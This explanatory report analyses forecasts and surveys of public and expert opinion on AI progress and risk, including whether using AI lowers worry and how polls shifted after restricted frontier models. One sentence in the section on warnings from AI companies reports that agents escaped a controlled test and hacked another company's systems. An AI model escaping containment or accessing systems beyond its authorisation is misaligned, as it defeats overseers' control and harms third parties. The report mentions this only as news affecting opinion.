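Most of LEAP's questions have years to run, but two can already be checked against events. LEAP collected its forecasts about software tasks between 20 April and 11 May 2026, when the best AI on METR's benchmark could complete 1.5-hour tasks with 80% success. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. That passed the public's median forecast for the whole year and came within 20 minutes of the experts' median. Mythos 5 followed in June, so AI has very probably passed the experts'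 forecast too.

The forecasts of eight-hour tasks look even worse. Going from 3 hours to 8 takes about 1.4 doublings. The public's medians have that step lasting from the end of 2026 until 2037, which implies that the time horizon doubles about once every seven years. The experts' medians imply a doubling roughly every three years. METR measured a doubling every 131 days for models since 2023, using tasks that a model completes half the time. At that rate, the same step would take about six months. Each median comes from a separate question, so few individuals may have held exactly these views. Still, both groups expected progress to slow sharply, the public more so than the experts.

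Experts and the public both underestimated AI's progress on the hardest mathematics. In 2025 experts gave AI a 10% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, and the public's forecasts were similar. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to one of these problems, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that on 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The proof ran to 17 million lines of computer code, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof-checking programs within a day.

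The Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before it awards a prize, and many forecasters who gave low odds thought this ruled out 2027 or even 2030 however good AI became. Their forecasts were partly about the timing of the prize, not just what AI could do. Others wrongly believed that AI could not do creative mathematics of this kind.

An older tournament by the same institute shows that specialists have underestimated AI before. In 2022, before ChatGPT, experts and superforecasters estimated the probabilities of AI reaching various scores on three benchmarks and winning a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad. On average, experts gave the actual outcomes a 24.6% chance and superforecasters gave them 9.7%. For the gold medal alone, the figures were 8.6% and 2.3%. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse than either group across all 38 resolved questions,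 but these included the price of hydrogen and the spread of nuclear weapons, so the result doesn't show that they underestimated AI in particular.

People who follow AI closely can do better over short periods. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the combined forecasts in its survey for 2025 were about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue, and too high on how much the public would care about AI.

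The public has therefore lagged somewhat further behind AI's progress than the experts on software, but no further on the hardest mathematics. In both cases, the difference between the two groups was small compared with how far both lagged. Weak free models can't explain an error that people with much better access also made. LEAP's experts include technical staff at frontier AI companies, some of whom can use unreleased models. Yet industry professionals made much the same forecasts as economists, computer scientists and policy researchers. Only 32 of 408 comparisons between these groups were statistically significant, when chance would produce about 20. The comparisons should have revealed any large effect of access, and they showed none. A modest effect is still possible because the groups were small and not everyone in industry works on frontier models.

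None of these forecasts or polls is recent enough to reflect the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) reported the proof to a general audience three days after the announcement. If YouGov repeated its question about complex reasoning now, the change since July would give a first idea of how much such news affects what people think AI can do.

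## Whether people who use AI more worry less

Most surveys find that people who use AI often worry less about it than other people do. This agrees with the British experiment, in which half an hour with ChatGPT lowered the share of people who saw AI as a threat to humanity. But nobody assigned the people in these surveys to use AI, so the users may have been less worried before they started. And when pollsters ask workers about their own jobs, frequent users are more afraid than others.

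### Use and worry in 37 countries

The largest comparison comes from a survey that the polling company Gallup is running with Microsoft. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) presented the first results, from 37 countries, in September. Gallup interviewed about 1,000 people in each country between April and July, according to Begeek's *IA : aux États-Unis, même les usagers quotidiens restent inquiets* (2026), and asked those who had heard of AI how they felt about it. In 34 countries, more people reported positive feelings than negative ones.

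Daily AI users usually worried less than other people in the same country. *Опрос Gallup показал разрыв между массовым использованием ИИ и страхом* (Antipov, 2026) gives figures for the US and Canada.

| Share who feel worried about AI | Daily users | Less frequent users | Never used AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 68% | 80% | 74% |
| Canada | 54% | 72% | 69% |

Occasional users worried at least as much as people who had never used AI, so worry doesn't fall steadily with use. Perhaps people who try AI and dislike it use it rarely, while those who like it use it daily. Daily users would then worry less even if using AI had reassured nobody.

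Trust in the accuracy of AI's answers rises with use. In the US, 8% of people who had never used AI had a lot of trust in it, compared with 15% of those who used it less than weekly, 26% of weekly users and 45% of daily users. People who find AI accurate have less reason to fear that it is unreliable, but this doesn't make powerful AI less of a concern.

Gallup's question about worry measured concern rather than belief about risk. Gallup didn't ask what people were worried about, so someone who feared that AI would kill us and someone who disliked AI-written homework could both answer yes. In *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, Lau and Nugroho describe 48 test interviews in four countries. Gallup first asked whether AI made people more hopeful or more worried, but many refused to choose. One South African, for example, proudly called ChatGPT his company's fifteenth employee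 but also feared that AI would kill us. Gallup therefore asked a separate yes-or-no question about each emotion.

Using AI may make people more comfortable with it, or people who already trust AI may be more willing to use it. Gallup doesn't claim that using AI calms people. In an interview for *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026), Pablo Diego-Rosell, the senior scientist who presented Gallup's results, said the biggest unanswered question is which explanation is true.

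### The worried West

Comparing countries gives the opposite result from comparing people within them. The US was the most worried at 74%, followed by the Netherlands (67%), Canada (64%), the UK (63%), New Zealand (61%), Ireland (60%) and Malta (57%). In these seven rich Western countries, an average of 29% of people used AI daily, compared with 17% in the other 30. Gallup calls this the "Paradox of the Worried West".

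The two results are compatible because the differences between countries are much larger than any effect of use could be. Suppose daily use caused the whole 12-point gap in worry between Americans who use AI daily and those who use it less often. If the share of daily users then rose from 17% to 29%, worry in the country would fall by only about 1.4 points (12% of 12). By comparison, the US and Malta are 17 points apart. Even American daily users were slightly more worried than the Dutch public as a whole.

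So something other than use must explain most of the worry in these countries. Diego-Rosell suggested that a country's general mood may affect how people feel about AI. Negative feelings outweighed positive ones only in the US, Egypt and Palestine, and people in all three may already have been anxious about other things. Gault pointed out that Americans had spent months hearing from company insiders that AI could end all life on Earth. Either the general mood or these warnings would affect both users and non-users.

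Wealth and heavy use don't seem to be enough to make a country worry. Singapore had the highest share of daily users (46%), and 77% of its people who knew about AI expected it to help the country. The first survey's 37 countries didn't include France or Germany, but a Public First poll of 15 countries, described in GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern*, did. In that poll, the US and Canada were the most negative about AI's effect on society, followed by France, the UK and Germany, so the pattern doesn't depend on one company's questions.

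### How selection creates a gap

A selection effect can make users look calmer even if using AI changes nobody's mind. Suppose that half of 1,000 people are relaxed about new technology, and 30% of them worry about AI. The other half are wary, and 80% of them worry. If 60% of the relaxed people and 20% of the wary people use AI every day, and daily users worry at the same rate as others in their group, a survey would find that 42.5% of daily users worry about AI, compared with about 63% of everyone else.

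| | Daily users | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Relaxed people | 300, of whom 90 worry | 200, of whom 60 worry |
| Wary people | 100, of whom 80 worry | 400, of whom 320 worry |
| Share who worry | 42.5% | 63.3% |

Users are 21 points less likely to worry, and none of the difference comes from using AI. Selection can also hide an effect in the opposite direction. If daily use raised the share of worriers by 10 points among both relaxed and wary users, 52.5% of users would worry. That share would still be 11 points lower than among everyone else, so a pollster would report that users worry less even though using AI had made them worry more.

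A pollster who knew which people were relaxed and which were wary could find the 10-point rise by comparing users with non-users within each group. Researchers try to do this by adjusting for people's traits, but they can adjust only for the traits they measured.

Concern about AI can differ widely between groups even in surveys that don't measure AI use. Pew Research Center (2025) found that 52% of Greeks who went online less often were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 20% of those who were online almost constantly. This second group is probably younger and more comfortable with technology. It is also likely to use AI more, so some of the same gap would appear in a survey of AI use.

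Worry can also cause people to avoid AI. *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (2026) starts from this possibility and uses British government surveys of 9,172 adults to study whether the gap in use between men and women is associated with a difference in how risky they think AI is for society. Both effects could occur at once, with worry keeping some people from using AI and use making others less worried.

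### Adjusting for other differences

Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, compared people with and without experience of tools such as ChatGPT. They surveyed 1,330 US adults in May 2024, from a commercial panel that matched the census on traits such as age and education but was not a random sample. They adjusted for gender, race, education, income, party, religiosity, trust in science, support for caution about new AI, and support for Silicon Valley's freedom to innovate.

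Survey respondents reported how often they used such a tool, but the size of the standard errors suggests that the analysis reduced this to whether they used one at all. The table presents the coefficients on that assumption, with intervals calculated from the standard errors.

| Outcome, on a scale from 1 to 7 | Users compared with non-users | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Concern about uses of AI | −0.26 | −0.42 to −0.10 |
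| Support for developing AI further | +0.86 | +0.70 to +1.02 |
| Belief that benefits outweigh risks | +0.65 | +0.47 to +0.83 |
| Expectation of positive effects | +0.53 | +0.39 to +0.67 |

People who had used ChatGPT were only slightly less concerned than people who hadn't. The difference was about 4% of the scale's range, roughly the same as the difference between men and women. Users were also more supportive of continuing to develop AI, and that difference was more than three times as large. In December 2025, 77% of Americans said they used AI and 70% were concerned about its increasing use, according to Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026). At least 47% therefore both used AI and were concerned about it.

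The adjustments don't solve the selection problem. The results table in Palm and colleagues' paper includes no adjustment for age, even though younger people use chatbots more. Some of the other adjustments could hide a real effect. If using ChatGPT makes people more favourable to Silicon Valley, and this makes them less concerned, then adjusting for their opinion of Silicon Valley removes part of the effect of using ChatGPT.

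The concern score also averages eight different worries, including fake election photos, an AI robot that recommends cancer treatment, a threat to one's own job, kindergarten robots shaped like kittens, and robots that become conscious. None of the eight is about AI killing large numbers of people. A person's score might stay the same if she became less worried about kindergarten robots and more worried about her job.

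### Fear for one's own job

Workers who use AI often are more likely than others to fear losing their jobs. Makridis, in *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do*, analysed four waves of Gallup surveys of US employees from 2023 to early 2026. In most waves, workers who used AI daily or several times a week were more than twice as likely as less frequent users to think technology was very likely to eliminate their job within five years. The gap was largest in 2024, at 6.7 percentage points. Only 3% to 4% of all workers thought this, and most of the frequent users did not.

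This doesn't contradict the finding that daily users are less worried about AI in general. A programmer who uses AI all day may enjoy it and not fear it as a technology, but also notice that it now does half her work. The small minority who expect to lose their jobs would barely affect a national figure for general worry.

Makridis writes that AI use raises anxiety about jobs, but selection could explain this pattern too. A programmer has more use for AI than a roofer does, and more reason to fear being replaced by it. Makridis also found that workers were more likely to fear for their jobs if AI could do more of the tasks in their occupation. The British experiment found no average change in people's fear for their own jobs, but participants used a chatbot for only half an hour, and working with one for a year might have a different effect.

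Comparing employers avoids some of the problem, because employees rarely decide whether their company adopts AI. In 2026, Gallup found that 18% of US employees thought their job was likely to disappear within five years, compared with 23% of those whose employer had adopted AI. But companies are more likely to adopt AI if it can do their employees' work.

### From society's risk to one's own

People tend to worry more about what AI will do to society than about what it will do to them. Travis M.'s *What's scaring people about AI?*, a US study from October 2025, found that 55% of respondents were highly concerned about its effects on society, while only 2.4% were more worried for themselves than for society. People also tend to be more hopeful about what AI will do for them than for their country. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that, among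 those who knew about AI, a majority expected it to improve their daily lives in 25 of the 37 countries Gallup polled, but a majority expected it to benefit their country in only 18.

In a Pew survey of 5,145 workers, about 71% expected AI to have a major impact on workers in general over the next 20 years, but only 40% expected one on themselves. Ford (2026) examined whether using AI narrows this gap, using the survey data in *Substance or Spectacle?*, a bulletin from the Phoenix Center, a policy institute in Washington.

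Ford considered three possibilities for how heavy AI use affects workers. It could make their own risk more vivid, reassure them by showing them AI's mistakes, or make no difference because people always think bad things happen to others. Critics of weak public models fear something close to the second possibility.

The results fitted the first one best. Among workers who expected AI to have a major impact on workers in general, 49% of light users and 59% of heavy users also expected a major impact on themselves. Among those who didn't expect a major impact on workers in general, about 9% of both light and heavy users expected one on themselves. These comparisons adjust for industry, income, education, age and other traits.

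But the survey is weak evidence about how chatbots affect people. Pew conducted it in mid-December 2022, less than three weeks after ChatGPT appeared. Ford counted 35% of workers as heavy users because they said they used AI at least several times a day, but few of them can have been referring to chatbots. Gallup (2025) later found that nearly all Americans regularly used products containing AI, but almost two thirds didn't know it. Ford's heavy users may therefore differ from other workers mainly in recognising that they are using AI.

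The survey question also asked about a "major impact" without specifying whether it would be harmful, so Ford's analysis would count a worker who expected AI to double her pay as "concerned". The regressions in the bulletin predict only the expected impact on the worker, so they don't test Ford's claim that heavy users were no more concerned about society.

Ford suggests that other workers will come to see AI's impact on them the way heavy users already do. That prediction goes well beyond what a survey taken at one moment can show. Ford acknowledges that some people may use AI more because they already connect it with their own work.

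### Knowing about AI and using it

Knowing about AI may affect fear differently from using it. Regular users in Mishra's analysis were hardly better than others at explaining how a chatbot produces its answers, so a survey of heavy users doesn't show what well-informed people think.

*Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (Hirabayashi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) provides an early comparison by knowledge of AI. Its April 2024 survey had 273 valid answers, 98 from students who had taken a computer science class on AI and 175 from students who hadn't. Those who had taken a class expected AI to overtake people sooner. About half of them thought it would be more capable than humans in almost all regards within 30 years, compared with around 40% of the whole sample, which implies roughly a third of the students without a class.

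Students who had taken a class were also more likely to agree that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. If the class had made no difference and the two groups were otherwise alike, a gap at least this large would arise by chance in about 1 in 200 surveys (p = 0.005). For the question about capability, the figure is about 1 in 42 (p = 0.024).

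Nearly nine in ten of the students already used generative AI, so the comparison is mostly between users who had studied AI and users who hadn't. The result fits the consequence link, because the group with higher capability beliefs also took the danger more seriously. But students choose their classes, and someone who thinks AI will transform the world has a good reason to take an AI class. Computer science students were also overrepresented in the sample, and two of the four authors belonged to a student AI safety group that helped run the survey. If the group's members were especially likely both to take AI classes and to answer, the gap in the sample would be larger than the gap among Harvard students in general.

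Studies of AI literacy, or how well people understand AI, don't settle the question. Palm and colleagues summarise German research by Said and others in which people who knew more about AI saw lower risks and greater benefits. They also describe a study by Horowitz and others in which people with more knowledge and experience of AI were more supportive of self-driving vehicles and AI surgery, but not of autonomous weapons. Futurism's *Désabusé et Méfiant*, by contrast, cites earlier research in which people trusted AI less as they came to understand it better.

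These results could all be right, because the studies measured different things. Learning how a chatbot makes things up should lower a person's trust in its answers, but it needn't make her think AI is dangerous. She might even become less afraid if she had imagined the chatbot had plans of its own. Someone who learns how quickly AI is improving could reasonably worry more about what comes next.

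Hearing a lot about AI is different from using it. Pew Research Center found that 39% of South Koreans who had heard a lot about AI were more excited than concerned, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little. People who like a new technology probably seek out news about it, as with nanotechnology.

There is least evidence on whether people who use AI more worry less about catastrophe. The large surveys that compare users with non-users ask about worry in general, about jobs or about a mixture of applications. The Harvard survey asked about extinction but compared people by the classes they had taken. It also recorded which users paid for AI (30% did), so its data could show whether paying users took extinction more seriously than free users. That comparison is much more directly relevant to the concern that weak public models shape beliefs about AI risk.

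### Following the same people

Researchers can reduce the selection problem without an experiment by surveying the same people repeatedly. In the example of relaxed and wary people, surveying the daily users before and after they started using AI would show the share who worry rising from 42.5% to 52.5%. Their temperament was the same both times, so it couldn't explain the change.

The Gallup data on workers come from such a panel. *The Organizational Transmission of AI* (Makridis, 2026) describes more than 30,000 US employees surveyed between 2023 and early 2026. The share who used AI frequently rose from under 10% to over 27% in that time, so many workers must have become frequent users, which allows the before-and-after comparisons that the method needs.

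Published comparisons of the same workers over time have so far dealt mainly with management. In *The Sum of All (Workplace) Fears*, Makridis finds that the link between frequent AI use and fear of losing one's job was 6.8 points weaker among workers who gave their employer the highest rating for respect, and 11.1 points weaker among those who felt that the organisation cared about their wellbeing. Good management made little difference to the job fears of people who seldom used AI. The effect of AI use on fear may therefore depend on whether an employer presents AI as help or as a replacement, which has little to do with how strong the model is.

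A panel study can't rule out other causes that change at the same time as AI use. If a company introduces AI and announces job cuts in the same month, its employees will use AI more and become more afraid, but the announcement may have caused the fear. A worker who becomes afraid may also start using AI to keep up.

Other studies use parts of this approach. *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* used 2023 and 2024 surveys of different people, so it matched similar respondents across the two years. *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* (2026) followed the same people, employees of a state transport department, before and after eight weeks with Microsoft's Copilot. But it measured their opinions of the tool, not of AI's dangers, and it asked first what they expected and later what they had experienced. News about AI during those eight weeks could also have changed their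 answers, and only a similar group without Copilot would show by how much.

OpenAI's release schedule could supply such a group. In December 2026 it extended its Dots agents to Plus subscribers but not to Go subscribers. A pollster who had surveyed both groups in November could ask the same questions again in the spring and compare how much each group's answers had changed. The comparison should include Plus subscribers who never tried an agent, because people who choose to try one may again be calmer to begin with. The pollster would also need to ask separately about respondents' own jobs, society and catastrophe, since using an agent to book a holiday could easily make someone more afraid for her job without changing her mind about extinction.

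## How opinion moved as AI spread

If using AI makes people worry less about it, public concern should fall as use spreads. ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 allows a rough test, because a few researchers had already surveyed people about AI and asked the same questions again in 2023. In Switzerland and the United States, opinion turned against AI between the surveys. American concern has since stayed near its 2023 level, though about half of adults now use chatbots.

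### Before and after ChatGPT

Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,514 Swiss adults in early 2022 and 1,488 in the summer of 2023 for *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*. Both groups rated how acceptable it would be for an AI system to make seven kinds of decision, such as spotting fake news, granting a loan, diagnosing a patient or releasing a prisoner. Acceptance fell significantly for four of the seven. On average across all seven, the share of answers that called an AI decision "not acceptable at all" rose from 24% to 30%. The share who wanted a human to decide without any help from AI rose from 18% to 26%.

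By the second survey, 45% of respondents had tried ChatGPT. But in both surveys, Baumann and colleagues told people to think of AI systems already in use, and gave examples such as Alexa, facial recognition and Amazon's recommendations. The examples included no chatbot like ChatGPT, and ChatGPT doesn't decide who gets a loan or is released from prison. Seeing or hearing about one kind of AI seems to have changed people's opinion of other kinds.

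The study can't establish whether using ChatGPT or hearing about it had this effect. But acceptance fell among people without university degrees, while it held fairly steady among graduates. Graduates were probably more likely to have tried ChatGPT, since nearly four in five of the account holders in the British experiment had degrees. If so, much of the decline was among people with less first-hand experience.

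Those people would still have heard a lot about AI, because the share of Swiss news stories mentioning it tripled. Baumann and colleagues suspect that stories about chatbots' errors and biases made people more sceptical. In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) found a similar surge from January 2023 in the opinion pages of leading Swedish newspapers. They identified 74 pieces about AI published between 2000 and October 2023. Of these, 31 focused on near-term risks, such as unreliable police software, and 11 on long-term or existential risks. The other 32 made no central argument about risk.

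The near-term warnings increased most after ChatGPT's release. Opinion pieces are only a small part of what people read, and these come from a different country. Still, reading about biased police software, unlike asking ChatGPT for a recipe, gives someone a direct reason to object to AI deciding on parole.

For *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2025), Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues asked US adults directly about harm. They surveyed 1,232 people in late 2021 and 1,169 different people in April and May 2023.

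| Share who agreed that AI may harm | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Them personally | 50.7% | 58.7% |
| People in the USA | 64.5% | 70.4% |
| Future generations | 69.2% | 74.7% |

People also came to think AI was slightly more capable. Their average rating of how much it thinks analytically rose from 63 to 67 on a 100-point scale. The consequence link predicts that capability beliefs and risk beliefs will rise together, but the study surveyed different people each time, so it can't show that the same people changed both beliefs. The share who thought some existing AI was sentient didn't change significantly, so people weren't simply giving higher answers to everything.

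In an additional survey in mid-2023, respondents gave large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, an average of 58 for analytical thinking, well below the 67 that the earlier 2023 respondents had given AI in general. People therefore don't seem to have judged all AI by chatbots, though some may not have realised that ChatGPT was a language model, even though the survey defined the term.

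Local US policymakers also became more negative about AI. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected county, municipal and township officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023. The share who expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%. Support for government regulation rose from 56% to 74%. Among Republicans it rose from 43% to 68%, and among Democrats from 75% to 84%, which halved the gap between the parties.

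Officials who expected more harm from AI also tended to want more regulation, which fits the consequence link. But about half of them felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, so some probably supported regulation without a clear idea of what AI could do. Hatz and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out other influences. Between the two surveys, GPT-4 came out, Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot, and an open letter signed by AI researchers and executives called for a six-month pause in advanced development. None of these studies can separate the effect of ChatGPT from the effects of later events.

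### One jump, then little change

Since 2021, Pew has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The table gives the results reported in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026).

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
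| Equally both | 45% | 46% | 36% | 38% | 38% | 37% |
| More excited | 18% | 15% | 10% | 11% | 10% | 9% |

Nearly all of the rise in concern came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Since then, the figure has changed by at most two points a year. Roser (2026) notes in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* that Pew worded the question slightly differently in 2021, though Pew treats the results as one trend.

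Opinion may have changed in ways the steady total doesn't show. Someone who was already more concerned than excited in 2023 would give the same answer even if they had since become much more worried. Park also reports that concern among young adults has continued to rise.

Roser compared Pew's result with four other recent surveys that recruited people at random. In all five, more Americans were negative about AI than positive, but the margin depended on the question. Many people chose a middle answer when pollsters offered one, so comparing polls that asked different questions can easily suggest a change in opinion that never happened. Only polls that repeat the same question can show a trend reliably, and Our World in Data, which published Roser's comparison, says long-run comparable data on AI are rare.

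### What more users should have done to worry

Suppose 40% of chatbot users and 60% of non-users worry about AI, and the share of adults who use chatbots grows from 33% to 49%. If neither group's rate of worry changes, overall worry falls about three points, from 53.4% to 50.2%, because more adults are in the less worried group. The 49% matches Pew's finding for February 2026. The other numbers are assumptions, including the 33%, which represents use in 2024.

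Pew's measure of concern was 51% in 2024 and 52% in 2026. This calculation predicts a three-point fall, so the 2026 figure is about four points higher than expected. Sampling error could account for two or three of those points. If the rest is real and the assumptions are roughly right, worry must have grown among users, non-users or both.

This doesn't mean anyone became more worried. In the next table, 160 of 1,000 adults start using chatbots. Half of these new users worry about AI, and nobody changes their mind.

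| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 330, of whom 132 worry (40%) | 490, of whom 212 worry (43%) |
| Non-users | 670, of whom 402 worry (60%) | 510, of whom 322 worry (63%) |
| Everyone | 534 worry (53%) | 534 worry (53%) |

Worry has risen by three points among both chatbot users and non-users, even though the same 534 people worry as before. The new users were more worried than existing users but less worried than the remaining non-users, so their switch raised the average in both groups. A pollster could truthfully report that worry was growing among chatbot users, although no individual user had become more worried.

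Two main explanations could account for concern staying flat while use grew. Using chatbots may have little lasting effect on worry, in which case new users kept the worries they already had. Or use may calm people while something else worries them by about the same amount. The first explanation requires less coincidence. It also fits Noy and Zhang's experiment, in which the differences in worry and excitement after a first encounter with ChatGPT had disappeared two weeks later. But the second remains possible, especially since fear for jobs has grown.

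Many people must have changed their minds when Pew's figure rose by 14 points in 2023, because people switching groups can't raise the total. News and public debate could have changed far more minds than chatbot use did, because they also reach people who never open a chatbot.

### Models people could only hear about

The public could react to Anthropic's Mythos even though almost nobody could use it. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing, in which companies such as Apple, Google and JPMorganChase would use the model to find and fix flaws in important software. Willison (2026) writes in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* that the model had already found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. As with GPT-2 in 2019, the public got a description of a model that its developer considered too risky to release.

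Few people could have judged Mythos from experience with a weaker model from the same company. In three surveys in March and April, Epoch AI (2026) and the polling company Ipsos found that only 3% to 4% of US adults had used Claude in the previous week.

YouGov (2026) finished surveying 1,099 US adult citizens five days before the announcement. Eight weeks after the announcement, *The Economist* and YouGov polled 1,604 people on a similar question. Weimer (2026) describes the results in *Americans See AI’s Promise. They Just Don’t Trust It*.

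| Expected effect of AI on one's own life | 31 March to 2 April | 29 May to 1 June |
|---|---|---|
| Somewhat or very negative | 28% | 35% |
| Somewhat positive | 23% | 28% |
| Very positive, neither, or not sure | 48% | 37% |

The negative share rose seven points, which is more than chance would usually produce. But the "somewhat positive" share rose five, which is hard to explain if Mythos had simply frightened people. The news may have pushed undecided people in both directions, or the second poll may have presented the question in a way that drew fewer neutral answers. There was also a lot of other AI news in those eight weeks.

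Many people may never have heard of Mythos. Two weeks after the announcement, half of US adults were unfamiliar with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, according to Verasight's *Half of Americans don't know who Dario Amodei is* (2026). Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) found that 51% had heard of Claude, compared with 90% for ChatGPT. These figures are only indirect evidence, because someone can remember a news story about a dangerous AI and forget who made it. No published poll seems to have asked people whether they had heard of Mythos and what they concluded from it.

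This case would have been best used to test whether hearing about a frontier model changes what people believe AI can do. In a survey before the announcement, YouGov asked how AI compared with professionals at various tasks, both now and in ten years, which provided a good baseline.

| Share who thought AI better than professionals | Now | In ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Creating software | 34% | 37% |
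| Scientific research | 26% | 28% |
| Diagnosing medical conditions | 22% | 31% |
| Driving cars | 14% | 22% |

The public expected hardly any progress in software or science over a decade. If YouGov had repeated these questions in May, it could have shown whether news of Mythos raised those expectations. In July, it asked instead whether AI thinks better than the average person.

OpenAI's Sol is harder to study. It also began as a preview for selected organisations, but Axios reported in July that a broader release had followed. In June, US export controls took Anthropic's public model, Fable, offline worldwide for nearly three weeks. Polls taken months apart can't separate the effect of a short preview from the effect of other news.

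Pew ran its 2026 survey from 22 to 28 June, eleven weeks after the Mythos announcement. Its general measure of concern was 52%, two points higher than in 2025, a difference that could easily be sampling error. If the restricted models made Americans much more worried, it didn't show up in this measure, which could also have missed a change in what people thought AI could do.

### Polls that seem to show a trend

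Comparing different pollsters' results could suggest a Mythos effect that may not exist. *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (RealClearPolling, 2026) describes a January Fox News poll in which 59% thought AI was moving too fast. *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (Tech Newsday, 2026) gives a figure of 71% from an Economist/YouGov poll in May. Mythos came between the two polls. But the share was 63% in the Pew survey that Axios cited in July, and 64% in an autumn poll by the research centre AP-NORC, reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026).

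It is unlikely that by spring 12% of Americans had become alarmed and by summer more than half of them had calmed down. The pollsters used different samples and questions, which could produce gaps this large even if opinion had not changed.

Comparing 2023 with 2026 creates a similar problem. In mid-2023, 49% of Anthis and colleagues' respondents thought AI development was too fast, ten points lower than in the Fox poll. But 19% answered "not sure", while almost everyone in the Fox poll chose one of the three speeds. Among the 2023 respondents with an opinion, 60% said "too fast", almost the same share as in the Fox poll.

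Polls about extinction are also hard to compare. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) found that in September 2026, 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". In 2023, 52% of Anthis and colleagues' respondents were concerned about the chance that AI will "cause the end of the human race". Concern may well have grown, but it is also easier to be concerned that AI could threaten survival than that it will end the human race. Roser reasonably takes the newer result to mean that most Americans believe there is a risk to human survival, but the question didn't measure how large they think the risk is.

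### Warnings from inside the companies

By September 2026, people had new reasons to worry that had little to do with their own use of AI. OpenAI had disclosed that its agents escaped a controlled test over the summer and hacked into another company's systems. An Anthropic researcher had left over fears that AI could threaten humanity, and another Anthropic scientist, Evan Hubinger, put the chance of this within a decade at more than 10%. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) describes these events alongside a poll of 1,277 adults, 69% of whom said they had followed news of major AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight.

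In that poll, 39% thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August and the highest since Reuters and Ipsos began asking in March. The rise is within the margin of error, so it is weak evidence that the warnings changed opinion. Views of AI were also worsening before any of these events and before Mythos. In March, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that Americans were using AI more while their views of it were getting worse.

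People seem to have taken the warnings as a reason to be cautious about AI, not to give it up. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% thought slowing AI development would be good and 13% thought it would be bad. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise reported that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it, and were optimistic about its scientific benefits.

Demand for regulation was already high before the warnings, so it is hard to tell whether they increased it. Before the Mythos announcement, 75% of YouGov's respondents wanted AI to be more regulated. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that, in the autumn, eight in ten adults wanted the government to prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. Quinnipiac found that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. The three survey questions were different, so the higher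 figures don't show an increase.

The warnings may have changed which dangers people think about, but Quinnipiac found in September that Americans still worried much more about people using AI to harm others than about future AI threatening humans. Better models could make both dangers worse, but someone can fear criminals using chatbots without believing that AI will ever act on its own.

### Jobs and electricity

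Fear of job losses has risen more clearly than general concern about AI. Gallup found that 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. Among adults under 30, the share rose from 62% to 75%.

YouGov (2026) found in February that young adults are also more likely to have used AI. Using it may have shown them that it could do entry-level work. But Gallup also found a nine-point rise among people aged 45 to 59, so use is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Layoffs, or news about them, could have made people in both groups more worried even if they learned nothing from a chatbot.

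Pollsters disagree about which age group is the most pessimistic. In March, Quinnipiac found that it was Generation Z, whose oldest members are in their late twenties. But in May, CBS News (2026) found that younger people were somewhat less likely than older people to expect job losses, and suggested that they might be less worried because they know AI better. Even if familiarity reassures young people, it did not prevent the sharp rise that Gallup measured among them.

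Some worries about AI don't depend on what it can do. In a poll from early 2026 that RealClearPolling describes, 29% named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern, 24% named blackouts, and 21% named job losses. Someone who thinks AI is useless may object to a new data centre more strongly than someone who thinks it is brilliant. Anger about electricity bills could therefore raise general concern about AI without changing what people believe it can do.

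### Politics

Worry about AI may also be growing more partisan. In late 2025, Anthropic surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans and found that their views on most questions differed little by party. By June 2026, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited, according to the Pew figures Roser reports. The gap looked much wider in September, when YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

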